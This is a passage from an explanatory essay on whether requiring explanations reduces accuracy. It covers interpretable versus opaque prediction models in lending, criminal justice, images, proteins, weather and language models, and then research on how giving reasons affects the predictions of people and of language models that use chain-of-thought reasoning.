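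A refused applicant would get less from this kind of explanation than the loan officer would, because the bank can't share other customers' files. It could say that most of the similar borrowers had defaulted, but Regulation B requires it to name facts about the applicant that counted against the loan.

### A separate rule for each applicant

Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, offer an explanation in terms of the applicant's own facts. Their method, TICL³, uses a newer version of the network, TabICLv2, to build a weighted sum for each new case:

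1. It fits one weighted sum to the network's predictions for all the past records.
2. It uses the network to find the 400 past records most similar to the new case.
3. It fits a second weighted sum to the errors that the first one leaves on those 400 records.
4. It adds the two sums together and predicts from the result.

The bank can then tell an applicant how much each fact added to the score. The researchers compared TICL³ with other models in 386 evaluations across four collections of datasets. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions for some of the models.

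| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (opaque) | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| TICL³ | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| CatBoost (opaque) | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| EBM | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

Averaged over all 386 evaluations, TICL³ is 1.1 points behind TabICLv2, the EBM is about 3.5 points behind, and logistic regression is about 8.5 points behind. The EBM is about 1.1 points behind CatBoost, so a researcher who treated boosted trees as the best black box would have found a much smaller accuracy gap for the EBM than one who included the newer TabICLv2 network. Any estimate of the gap can go out of date when black boxes improve or somebody finds a better explainable model.

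Eisenberg and colleagues also reran KernelICL, and the better of their two versions was about 2.4 points behind TabICLv2. The original gap was 0.2 points, but it was measured against an older opaque model and on different data, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Still, a method often does best in the paper that introduces it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* warns that researchers can unintentionally bias comparisons in favour of a new method they present, and the same caution applies to TICL³.

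The comparison used at most 1,600 training records from each dataset. Simple models tend to lose less accuracy than flexible ones when they have few training records, so a bank with millions of loans might find a larger gap.

TICL³'s explanation is also incomplete, as its inventors acknowledge. The weights show how the final sum produced the score, but not how the applicant's facts affected the choice of the 400 similar records. A borrower's job could have a weight of zero and still determine which past borrowers the network picked, and therefore all the other weights. A faster variant, which combines rules fitted in advance, gives every fact a weight of zero in 43.8% of its explanations on real data. In those cases, the prediction comes entirely from the parts of the method that the explanation leaves out.

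Much of the accuracy comes from having a separate rule for each case. On ten of the datasets, the single weighted sum from the first step got 76.1% of predictions right by itself, and the correction for similar cases raised this to 89.9%. A bank that published one set of weights for everybody would lose almost 14 percentage points on data like these. It could keep the higher accuracy by giving each applicant a personal set of weights, but then it might have to explain why late payments counted more against one customer than another.

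### The FICO contest

The best-known evidence that the accuracy gap is small comes from FICO's 2018 contest. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) explains that one team entered a fully interpretable model because each of the 23 facts in the records already had a clear meaning, and defaulters and repayers were about equally common. The team sorted the facts into ten groups, such as the length of the credit history, calculated a risk of default from each group, and combined the ten risks into one.

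The team's later paper, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, compares this model with many others. As part of its method, the team turned each number into a series of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the external risk estimate was below 64, below 71, below 76 or below 81. The researchers tested the other models both on these yes-or-no facts and on the original numbers.

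| Model | Correct with prepared facts | Correct with original numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Contest model | 73.8% | – |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 73.2% | 70.9% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Single decision tree | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 67.9% |

Preparing the data mattered more than choosing between boosted trees and logistic regression. If the team had given XGBoost only the original numbers, the team's own model would have appeared to win by 2.9 points. When XGBoost also had the prepared facts, the lead was 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. People who understand the data can choose such facts sensibly, and the black box benefits from their work too.

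The random forest was probably badly tuned, because it predicted worse than a single tree. Forests usually predict better, as they did in Breiman's tests. Some of the other models may have been badly tuned too. XGBoost's result is more convincing, because its AUC of 0.800 is almost the same as the 0.801 that Georgantas and Richiardi found for boosted trees on these records. The contest model's AUC was 0.806, so an interpretable model seems able to match boosted trees on this dataset.

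Rudin reports in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?* that IBM won first prize with a much shorter model, which uses six questions. It got 71.8% of predictions right, 2 percentage points fewer than the ten-group model, but its AUC was only 0.62. A bank that only needs to approve or reject applicants might accept the lower accuracy, but the short model would be a poor substitute for a bank that ranks its customers to set interest rates.

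FICO's contest covered one unusual dataset, in which about half the borrowers defaulted, and took place before anyone had built tabular foundation models. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared several of these models with CatBoost and logistic regression on a range of lending datasets, and found that the leading ones had an advantage across most of the range. The gap was narrower on a few datasets, so a lender whose records resemble FICO's might still do as well with an explainable model.

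### Three rules against COMPAS

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, found a model with three rules that is about as accurate as COMPAS at predicting which defendants in Broward County, Florida, would be arrested again within two years. It predicts a new arrest for anyone who fits one of these descriptions:

- a man aged 18 to 20;
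- a person aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
- a person of any age with more than three earlier offences.

The three-rule model predicts no arrest for everyone else. That it equals COMPAS reflects poorly on COMPAS, but is weak evidence about complex models in general. COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps the formula secret. The formula might be quite simple, in which case the three-rule model only matched another simple model.

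Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, found that COMPAS predicted recidivism correctly about 65% of the time on the Broward County records. A logistic regression that used only age and the number of earlier convictions was right about 67% of the time. A more flexible model that used seven facts about each defendant did no better than COMPAS, so extra flexibility didn't help, at least with those facts.

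Wang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction*, extended the comparison to records from Kentucky and to several kinds of crime. Interpretable models again did about as well as black-box models. But models built in one state were less accurate in the other, which suggests that courts should worry more about where a model was built than about whether it is complex.

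Comparisons on clean records can also miss errors that occur in use. Rudin points out that staff enter 137 answers by hand for a COMPAS survey. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99<sup>137</sup>, or about 75%. Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner, was denied parole after such a mistake led to a miscalculated score. The company behind COMPAS has replied that the risk score uses only six inputs, which would make an error in it much less likely. A defendant could check the three-rule model in a few seconds.

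### The Fragile Families contest

The Fragile Families Challenge seemed to give complex models a better opportunity. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes, including school grades, eviction and material hardship, for children in 4,242 American families at age 15. The teams could use almost 13,000 variables that social scientists had collected from each child's birth to age 9.

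The best models accounted for about 20% of the variation in grades and hardship, and about 5% of the variation in the other four outcomes. The organisers compared them with a regression on four variables. Three described the mother at the time of the birth, and the fourth was usually an earlier measure of the outcome. The best models were only slightly more accurate than this regression, even though many teams had used complicated machine learning.

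Family life surely has many entangled causes, so this result supports the idea that a complex model can add little accuracy even when causes are entangled. The surveys may have missed much of what mattered, leaving the data noisy, or 4,242 families may be too few to learn from when there are thousands of variables.

Later work makes the second reason more plausible for some outcomes. Savcisens and colleagues (2023), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, trained a network similar to a language model on detailed Danish records of the jobs, incomes and health of millions of people. It predicted early deaths more accurately than logistic regression. The study suggests that a small gap on a few thousand families might be larger with millions of people and fuller records, although death is a different outcome from eviction or school grades.

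### What an average can hide

In a study published in 2022, Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp and researchers at the business school INSEAD compared opaque and explainable models on 90 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They say in INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* that a more explainable model could replace a black box on almost 70% of the datasets without losing accuracy. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) repeats the claim.

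The study's own results are hard to reconcile with this. The best black box outperformed the best explainable model on 62 of the 90 datasets (68.89%). Most of the differences were small, so the popular articles may be counting a small loss as no loss. The black box was far ahead on a few datasets and the explainable model was far ahead on a few others, which an average would have hidden.

The study's design could also have widened or narrowed the gap. The researchers allowed an explainable model no more than seven parts, such as seven rules or seven end points of a tree. They left out EBMs, which would probably have narrowed the gap, and boosted trees, which would probably have widened it.

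Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, show how much results can vary even among seven datasets. They report F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms and reach 1 for perfect predictions. They averaged the scores over the possible outcomes, so rare outcomes count as much as common ones.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTAB | XGBoost (opaque) |
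|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.815 |
| Departing bank customers | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.957 |
| Type of forest | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 |
| Hand gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 |
| Car ratings | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.974 |

If we take the better of logistic regression and the decision tree in each row, the average gap with XGBoost is 0.06. But the gap is below 0.05 on five of the datasets, 0.10 for forests and 0.19 for gestures. A hospital or bank needs to know the gap on its own data, and the average is a poor guide to that. The choice of explainable model matters just as much, since using only logistic regression on the forest data would give a gap of 0.47.

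XNNTAB, the researchers' own model, nearly closes the gap on most of the datasets, and they call it fully interpretable. It is a neural network with an added stage that splits its internal signals into separate features. The prediction is a weighted sum of these features, and a second program looks for a short rule to describe each one, such as "unmarried, under 38 and with little education". But the program can't find a rule for every feature, and many rules describe only some of the cases in which their feature is active. Explaining one prediction about a forest means reading 115 rules on average, while a spam prediction involves only about three features, so its explanation is much easier to read.

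### Where researchers draw the line

Studies disagree about the size of the accuracy gap partly because they define explainable models differently. A decision tree with six levels of questions can have 64 end points. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* counts such a tree as interpretable, but the study with Goethals treated any model with more than 50 parts as a black box. If such a tree predicted well, the measured gap would be smaller under the first definition than under the second.

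Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), tested how well people understood different kinds of model instead of assuming that some were clearer than others. They recruited 168 people working in education and 168 working in property. Each person saw one black box and one interpretable model, and tried to predict each model's output for a particular student or house and name the input that mattered most. On average, people did about equally well with both kinds, and they found the interpretable models more confusing.

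One likely reason is that the researchers showed people more about the interpretable models, such as a diagram of the whole tree. Many people assumed that the first question in the tree was the most important, which wasn't always true. The result is a useful warning that a readable model may still need explaining. But the test doesn't show that people understood how the black box worked. They could often guess its output after seeing a list of its main inputs, and an auditor looking for an error needs much more than that.

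### Small differences on a large scale

Bell and colleagues found that the size of the accuracy gap depended on the task. One task was to identify houses worth at least $645,000 in King County, Washington, so that tax assessors could decide which homes to inspect. The best black box classified 89% of the houses correctly, and the best interpretable model 88%. A model that labeled every house as worth less than $645,000 would have scored 75%, because 75% of the houses were.

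The assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they needed to know which ones to visit first. Of the quarter that XGBoost ranked highest, 85% were worth at least $645,000, compared with 78% for the best interpretable model, a decision tree. The data covers about 21,600 houses, which allows about 5,400 inspections. Using XGBoost instead of the tree would direct roughly 380 more of them to houses worth at least $645,000.

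A 1-point difference became a 7-point difference on the measure that mattered to the assessors. This didn't happen in the other task, finding students at risk of failing, where XGBoost and logistic regression both scored 77% among the quarter of students they ranked highest. These are only two datasets, but they are a good reason for an office with limited staff to compare models at the number of inspections it will make.

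### Photographs

A photograph consists of millions of pixels which, unlike the columns of a table, have no meaning on their own. A scorecard that gave points to individual pixels would be useless, because moving the camera slightly would change them all. Researchers who want an explainable image model therefore usually keep a neural network and make its last steps understandable to people.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures. It might classify a bird as a red-bellied woodpecker because its head looks like the head of one in a training picture. Switching from an ordinary network to this design lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. When the researchers combined several such networks, the combination was about as accurate as some of the best opaque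 models of the time.

Rudin, who worked on this network, goes further and says that interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes even in computer vision. A newer example is a network for mammograms that first describes the edges of a lump and then uses the description to predict whether the lump is cancerous. Radiologists can check the description themselves, so it is a more useful explanation than a heat map of the image.

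The claim of equal accuracy depends on which networks are compared, though. Researchers usually compare an explainable network with an opaque one built on the same base, and a larger opaque network may do better than both. The explanations can also be hard to interpret. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that the bird network can rate two pieces of an image as alike when they look quite different to a person. Even a slight change, such as compressing the image file, could alter which parts it matched. As with the five past borrowers, people can see what the network compared but not which features made it rate them as similar.

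### Proteins and weather

For protein structures, no explainable model comes close to the accuracy of the opaque ones. In a 2020 contest, AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. The next-best method's error was 2.8 ångströms, but that method also relied on neural networks, so the difference doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring an explanation. The obvious explainable alternative is to simulate the forces between atoms as the protein folds, but for most proteins this takes far too much computing to produce a prediction.

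Weather forecasting allows a more direct comparison, because physical models already work well. They divide the atmosphere into small boxes and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. Neural networks such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast instead learn from decades of past weather. In 2023, GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physical model on 90% of 1,380 measures. A successor, GenCast, which gives probabilities for different kinds of weather, beat the leading physical system of that type on 97.2% of 1,320 measures in 2024. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs both physical systems, began issuing regular forecasts from its own neural network in February 2025 and reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures, including the paths of tropical storms.

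These gaps show how much accuracy is lost by requiring forecasts to come from known physical laws, not by requiring forecasts that a person can follow. Nobody can work through the billions of calculations in a physical model, just as nobody can in a neural network. Meteorologists understand the physical model's equations and can trace a forecast of heavy rain to a mass of warm, wet air, but they could trace it in much the same way using the maps that a neural network produces.

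The neural networks also depend on the physical models. They learn from a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model, and they usually start each forecast from an estimate of current conditions made the same way. A forecasting centre that had rejected physical models from the beginning would have had much less data for training them.

Physical models still have an advantage in unusual conditions. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang et al., 2025) compared physical models with neural networks on heat, cold and wind that exceeded everything in the networks' training data. The European physical model was consistently more accurate, and the networks tended to underestimate how extreme the weather would be. This is a case of distribution shift. Physical laws still apply on a record-breaking day, but the patterns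 in past weather may not. The gap is almost invisible when accuracy is averaged over ordinary days.

### Language models with few connections

The largest measured gap is in language. Nobody has written a short set of rules that holds a conversation or writes a program as well as a large neural network does. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to build a network designed from the start to be readable by people.

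In an ordinary language model, each unit connects to thousands of others, so it is hard to work out what any one unit does. The researchers forced almost all the connections in their models to zero during training, leaving as few as one in a thousand. They gave the models simple Python programming tasks. For each task, they removed as many units as they could without making the model fail, and studied what was left.

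One task was to close quoted text in Python with the same type of mark that opened it, single or double. The researchers found that one unit detects quotation marks of either kind and another distinguishes single from double. A later part of the model looks back to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The whole mechanism fits in a small diagram, and the researchers tested it by disabling parts of the model. The model still closed quotations correctly when they disabled everything outside the mechanism, but failed when they disabled the few connections in the diagram.

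Across the researchers' set of tasks, the working parts of the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing connections from a model of a given size made it less capable, but a larger model with the same number of connections could be both more capable and easier to read. The researchers had not managed to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of connections.

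According to the researchers, a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. Leo Gao told *MIT Technology Review* that the most capable sparse model was at best comparable to GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. Some of the extra computing is needed because chips handle scattered connections inefficiently, and better hardware or training methods might reduce it. For now, a developer with a fixed computing budget who insisted on this kind of readability would get a much less capable model.

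Even then, the developer could explain only parts of the model. The diagrams cover small tasks such as closing a quotation, and the researchers found more complicated mechanisms harder to describe completely. They have also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with links that translate between the two, so that people could use the readable sparse model to study the capable ordinary one. Developers would then have to check how faithfully the sparse model represents the ordinary one.

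## Predicting after giving reasons, in people and language models

A loan officer who expects to give reasons may judge applicants differently from the start, which could make the officer's predictions better or worse. The same could happen to a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

### Basketball fans and jam tasters

Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine tested whether giving reasons makes basketball predictions less accurate in a 1999 paper, which Tom Adams describes in the statistics magazine Significance. They asked self-described experts to predict the eight games in one round of the American college tournament, in 1995 and 1996. Some had to analyse every game and list three reasons for each prediction, while the others were told to follow their gut feelings and avoid analysis. Those who listed reasons picked 65.2% of the winners, compared with 70.4% for the intuitive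 group.

Both groups would have been more accurate if they had always picked the betting favourite, which won 78.1% of the time. If the fans chose their upsets at random, these figures would mean that the intuitive fans picked the favourite in about 86% of games and the fans who listed reasons in about 77%. Listing reasons would then have led to roughly one extra upset pick in every eleven games.

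The experiment built on earlier work on preferences. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of experts. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts (a correlation of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the correlation was 0.11 among students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Both those who analysed their reasons and those who rated every feature of every course made choices further from expert opinion.

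Agreement with experts is an odd test of a preference, since a student who likes very sweet jam isn't making a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used a better test, the students' own satisfaction. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had analysed their reasons were less happy with it a few weeks later. This is closer to prediction, because choosing a poster involves guessing which one you will enjoy. Wilson and LaFleur (1995) asked people to predict their own behaviour. Analysing their reasons for acting in a certain way made people more confident that they would, but made their predictions less accurate.

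### Larger tests

The basketball result depends on only 16 games. The favourites won 12 or 13 of them. If they had won only eight, picking extra upsets would not have made the fans' predictions less accurate.

In the master's thesis *No Evidence That Reasoned Analysis Impairs the Accuracy of (or Confidence in) Sports Forecasts*, Langbehn (2023) tried to replicate the finding that gut feelings lead to more accurate sports forecasts. None of the five experiments showed this advantage. Langbehn suggests that gut feelings may help only with subjective judgements, such as which poster to buy.

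Asking for details, as opposed to reasons, does seem to make predictions slightly less accurate. In *The Devil Is in the Specificity* (2013), Yoon, Suk and colleagues reported that people were worse at predicting the results of football matches when they had to give the exact score than when they only had to say whether the home team would win, lose or draw. The pattern appeared in commercial betting records and in three experiments. But the experiments had only 65, 86 and 100 participants, who predicted 16 to 18 matches. The researchers also paid one group for correct scores and the other for correct results, so people who had to give scores may have had less reason to think carefully about who would win.

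Kelly (2015), in *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, ran 19 experiments with 10,895 people and 724 professional games. Favourites often lose, so Kelly counted a prediction as wise if it named the bookmakers' favourite, whoever won. People who predicted only the winner made wise predictions 65.5% of the time, compared with 63.0% for people who predicted the score. Those who predicted only the winner did better in 17 of the 19 experiments.

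The effect on the number of correct predictions is tiny, though. Kelly's favourites won 57.7% of the time, so switching from a favourite to an underdog typically lowers the chance of being right by about 15 percentage points. Someone who makes that switch in 2.5% of games gets about four fewer predictions right per thousand. An experiment on 16 games could not reliably detect such a small effect, and Langbehn's experiments might have missed it too.

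A related finding about faces has replicated better in larger tests. In a 1990 study, people watched a video of a bank robbery, and those who then described the robber were worse at picking him out of a line-up. More than 20 laboratories repeated the experiment in 2014. Describing the robber just before the line-up lowered correct identifications by about 16 percentage points. When people described him straight after the video and saw the line-up 20 minutes later, the drop was about 4 points. Kelly notes that a 2015 meta-analysis challenged another well-known claim, that people make better complex choices after a distraction than after conscious thought.

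### How reasons could displace better cues

Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people notice more than they can put into words, so when asked for reasons they give more weight to what is easy to describe and less to the rest. A taster may respond to a jam's balance of sweet and sharp without being able to describe it, but can easily say that the jam is lumpy. When asked for reasons, the taster mentions the lumps, comes to think they matter and rates the jam accordingly. Thinking about reasons doesn't always change people's attitudes. According to Wilson and colleagues, it does so when the reasons that come to mind conflict with what people felt at first.

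If this is right, giving reasons shouldn't make people less accurate when they have the words for what they perceive. Joseph Melcher and Jonathan Schooler found some support for this in a 1996 study of wine. Describing a wine made regular drinkers worse at recognising it later, but didn't impair trained experts, who had the vocabulary, or novices, who had little skill to disrupt. *When giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (Mind Hacks, 2013) also reports that giving reasons doesn't distort experts' feelings in the same way. But Halberstadt and Levine's basketball fans considered themselves experts, and giving reasons still made their predictions worse. Perhaps watching a lot of basketball doesn't teach people to describe what they see, or the result was due to chance.

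Kelly's results suggest a different process, because people neglected cues that were very easy to state, namely the teams' win-loss records and which team was playing at home. When two teams were almost evenly matched, people who only picked winners were 17 percentage points more likely to choose a team if it had the slightly better record, and 14 points more likely if it was at home. People who also predicted scores gave less weight to both.

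Kelly's explanation is that predicting how many hits a baseball team will get, for example, makes people think about its batters and the opposing pitcher. The team's record already reflects most of this relevant information, so thinking about it adds little and takes attention away from the record. Predicting something plainly irrelevant first, such as the temperature outside an indoor arena, did no harm. People who did so made wise predictions 71.0% of the time, compared with 71.2% for people who only picked winners. When Kelly offered bonuses four or five times as large for some games, people reported thinking harder about those games but their predictions for them were no worse, so thinking too hard wasn't the problem.

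Adams describes a similar result from the psychologist Tina Kiesler and her team. The fans who scored highest on a test of basketball knowledge were the worst at picking winners. Their stated reasons showed that they relied on specific facts about the teams and paid too little attention to past results.

These two processes need different remedies. If a loan officer responds to something about applicants that the officer can't put into words, even a better form won't get it into the written justification. But if the officer neglects the default rate among similar borrowers, the bank can require every justification to start with that rate. Requiring reasons might then improve the officer's predictions.

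### Answering for a method or for a result

A bank can judge a loan officer by reviewing the reasons in the officer's files, which psychologists call process accountability, or by counting how many of the officer's loans go bad, which they call outcome accountability. Process accountability is close to an explanation requirement, while under pure outcome accountability nobody asks how the officer decided.

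Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that only certain kinds of accountability make people think more carefully. It helps if people learn, before forming a judgement, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, and is more interested in how people decided than in the outcome. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability nearly always affects decisions but doesn't always improve them, and that it can lead people to conform to their audience's views. For example, a loan officer who knows that the manager distrusts self-employed borrowers may find good-sounding reasons to refuse them.

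Whether giving reasons reduces accuracy also depends on the task. *When does explicit justification impair decision making?* (McMackin and Slovic, 2000) found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like an advertisement, but better at estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon. People can work out the length of a river from facts they can state, such as the width of South America, but they have less to reason from when they guess how strangers will react to an advertisement.

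Bart de Langhe and colleagues found a comparable difference in 2011 between people who had to answer for their method and people who had to answer for their results. Answering for the method improved accuracy when each cue added a fixed amount to the outcome. It made no difference when the outcome followed a curved rule, perhaps because people judge such outcomes better by remembering similar cases. In an earlier experiment, researchers filmed people as they learned to sort objects into categories. Filming made people worse at learning categories that they had to recognise by combining several features at once, but not categories that follow a simple rule.

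This evidence suggests that requiring explanations might do the most harm where causes interact, which would fit the argument from complexity. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen tested this directly in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (2017). In their first experiment, 144 people learned to rate how poisonous imaginary bugs were, from 0 to 50, using the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. The effect of one feature depended on the others, so an extra spot could matter more on a bug with long legs. People judged 25 bugs ten times each and learned the right answer after every judgement. One group also had to justify 20 of these judgements, at random moments, well enough for somebody else to reproduce them.

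When they later judged new bugs, people who had written justifications were off by 6.2 points on average, compared with 5.5 for people who had not. The difference was well within chance, and the data were more than five times as likely if justification had no effect as if it had one. Having to justify their judgements also didn't make people more likely to switch from remembering similar bugs to applying a rule. In a second experiment, each feature added a fixed amount, so justification should have helped, but the average error was 6.2 with justification and 5.8 without. The only clear effect was that people were less confident about a judgement they had just justified.

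The requirement to justify judgements in this test may have been too weak to change how people think. Participants justified only 8% of their judgements, and always after making them. A loan officer who has to explain every refusal to a manager is under more pressure.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a longer and more realistic experiment. More than a thousand people forecast world events for ten months, choosing from 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their method, their results, both or neither. People in the method group had to show that they followed guidelines for good forecasting, which included looking up how often similar events had happened.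 The results group learned the same guidelines, but the researchers judged them only on their results.

Forecasters who were held accountable were more accurate than those who weren't. Accountability for results improved accuracy more than accountability for methods, and the gap grew over the ten months. Forecasters accountable for both made better forecasts than those accountable only for their methods. The researchers had expected a similar pattern, because people who have to follow standard practice have less freedom to experiment and learn what works as conditions change.

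The method group, however, shared what they knew more effectively, which made the people who read their comments more accurate. So requiring an organisation's forecasters to explain themselves could make each of them somewhat less accurate while improving their colleagues' predictions.

Chang and colleagues point out that a comparison like this can never be entirely fair, because someone can always argue that better guidelines would have helped the method group. Still, the study randomly assigned many people and scored real predictions for most of a year, so it deserves more weight than the experiments on jam or bugs. In this study, having to justify their thinking did not ruin people's forecasts, but it wasn't the most effective kind of accountability either.

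Holding people accountable for their method seems to help most when they can state the relevant facts, the best way to combine those facts is stable, and colleagues need to learn from each other. Holding them accountable for results seems to help more when conditions keep changing and results arrive soon enough to learn from, but this is hard to do when results are slow or few. If a loan officer makes 100 loans a year, each with a 5% risk of default, the expected number of defaults is five, but chance alone will often make it three or seven. A bank that judged its officers on a single year's defaults would mostly be rewarding luck, so it might reasonably look at their reasons as well.

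### Where written steps help language models

Researchers can test language models more cleanly than people, because they can give a model the same question twice, once telling it to answer immediately and once telling it to reason in writing first. Whether this written reasoning, called a chain of thought, makes the answer more accurate is a separate question from whether it describes how the model reached the answer.

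Writing out the reasoning first clearly helps with calculation. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time and does a limited amount of computing for each piece. If it has to give the product of 47 and 36 immediately, it must do the whole multiplication at once. If it can first write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, it can use those written results and only needs to add them to get 1,692.

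Most tasks don't require written intermediate steps, however. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Zayne Sprague and colleagues combined results from more than 100 papers. On average, written reasoning improved accuracy by about 12 percentage points in mathematics and 7 in logic, but by less than one point on tasks that didn't involve mathematics, logic or symbol manipulation. These averages come from older models. They also include some losses in accuracy, and Sprague's team didn't identify which kinds of task were likely to cause them.

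### Tasks on which thinking hurts people

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such losses on six tasks, chosen because psychologists say people do worse on them when they think in words. The table shows how one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, did on five of them.

| Task | Answering directly | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a made-up word fits a hidden pattern | 87.5% | 64.4% |
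| Picking a face seen earlier from five similar ones | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Judging whether two statements contradict each other | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judging how much water to pour into a tilting cup | 38% | 40% |
| Choosing the best of four flats, when one is clearly best | 80% | 87% |

In the first task, a model saw 15 strings of letters that followed the same hidden rules and then had to judge whether a new string followed them too. Half of the new strings broke the rules by a single letter. Guessing would score 50%, and GPT-4o lost more than half of its advantage over guessing when it reasoned in writing first. Most of the other models lost between 2 and 9 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change. The largest drop in the paper, 36.3 points, is less convincing because it compares two different models, so some of it may have nothing to do with reasoning. OpenAI's o1-preview,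 which always reasons first, scored 57.7% on a subset of the questions, and GPT-4o scored 94.0% when it answered directly.

All six models tested on faces did worse after written reasoning, though for one the drop could easily be due to chance. This fits the idea that words describe faces poorly, especially when all five candidates share the same description.

The sixth task is the closest to an explanation requirement. A model had to learn to sort ten vehicles into two categories, and it received the right answer after every guess. One feature indicated the right category 80% of the time. Each vehicle also had a unique number plate, so a model could get all ten right by memorizing the category for each plate. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list to get all ten right when it answered directly, and 12.5 when it reasoned in writing. With written reasoning, it often still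 hadn't succeeded when the researchers stopped after 15 passes.

The model typically got stuck at eight correct answers out of ten, exactly the score that the 80% rule gives. The rule makes a good explanation because it is short and usually true, whereas the accurate method is only a list of ten cases. People who have to explain as they learn make a similar mistake. But when Liu and colleagues firmly instructed the model to match the number plates, written reasoning did not reduce its accuracy. So in this task, the model lost accuracy because it favored general rules, rather than because it had to write.

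Written reasoning helped language models on some of the tasks that people do badly on. The people in the original study of contradictions had no training in logic, whereas language models have been trained on a great deal of it. Choosing a flat overloads human memory, but a model can access every fact in its prompt. The results on these tasks varied, however. On one set of contradictions, reasoning lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 73.2% to 68.2%, and Llama 3.1 often failed to name a flat after reasoning.

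Liu and colleagues deliberately looked for tasks on which reasoning would fail, so their results don't show how often it does. To check whether their method of choosing tasks was better than luck, they drew 100,000 random samples from the comparisons that Sprague's team had collected. None had as large an average loss as their six tasks. Psychology therefore seems a useful guide to where written reasoning is risky, even though some of the original findings about people are in doubt.

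### Newer models with reasoning on and off

Many newer models let users turn reasoning on or off, so researchers no longer have to compare two different models. *SyntaxBench* (2026) did this on tasks that involve individual characters, such as finding the longest string in a list. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% with reasoning off and 81.9% with it on. For Gemma4-31B, the setting made little difference. A third model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, always reasons, so there is no score without reasoning to compare with its near-perfect results on some tasks. The paper still treats those results as a case where reasoning helps.

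*BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, also found mixed results. Extended reasoning helped models work out what somebody meant by a remark they had first taken literally. It hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where models sometimes changed a correct first answer to a wrong one.

*The Curse of CoT* (2025) examined why reasoning can fail when a model has to infer a pattern from examples. Models were bad at stating the pattern, but their final answers were better than their stated patterns would suggest. The paper concludes that a model also recognises the pattern without putting it into words, and that this partly makes up for its poor written reasoning. This resembles the explanation Wilson and Schooler proposed for their jam results, although the causes may differ.

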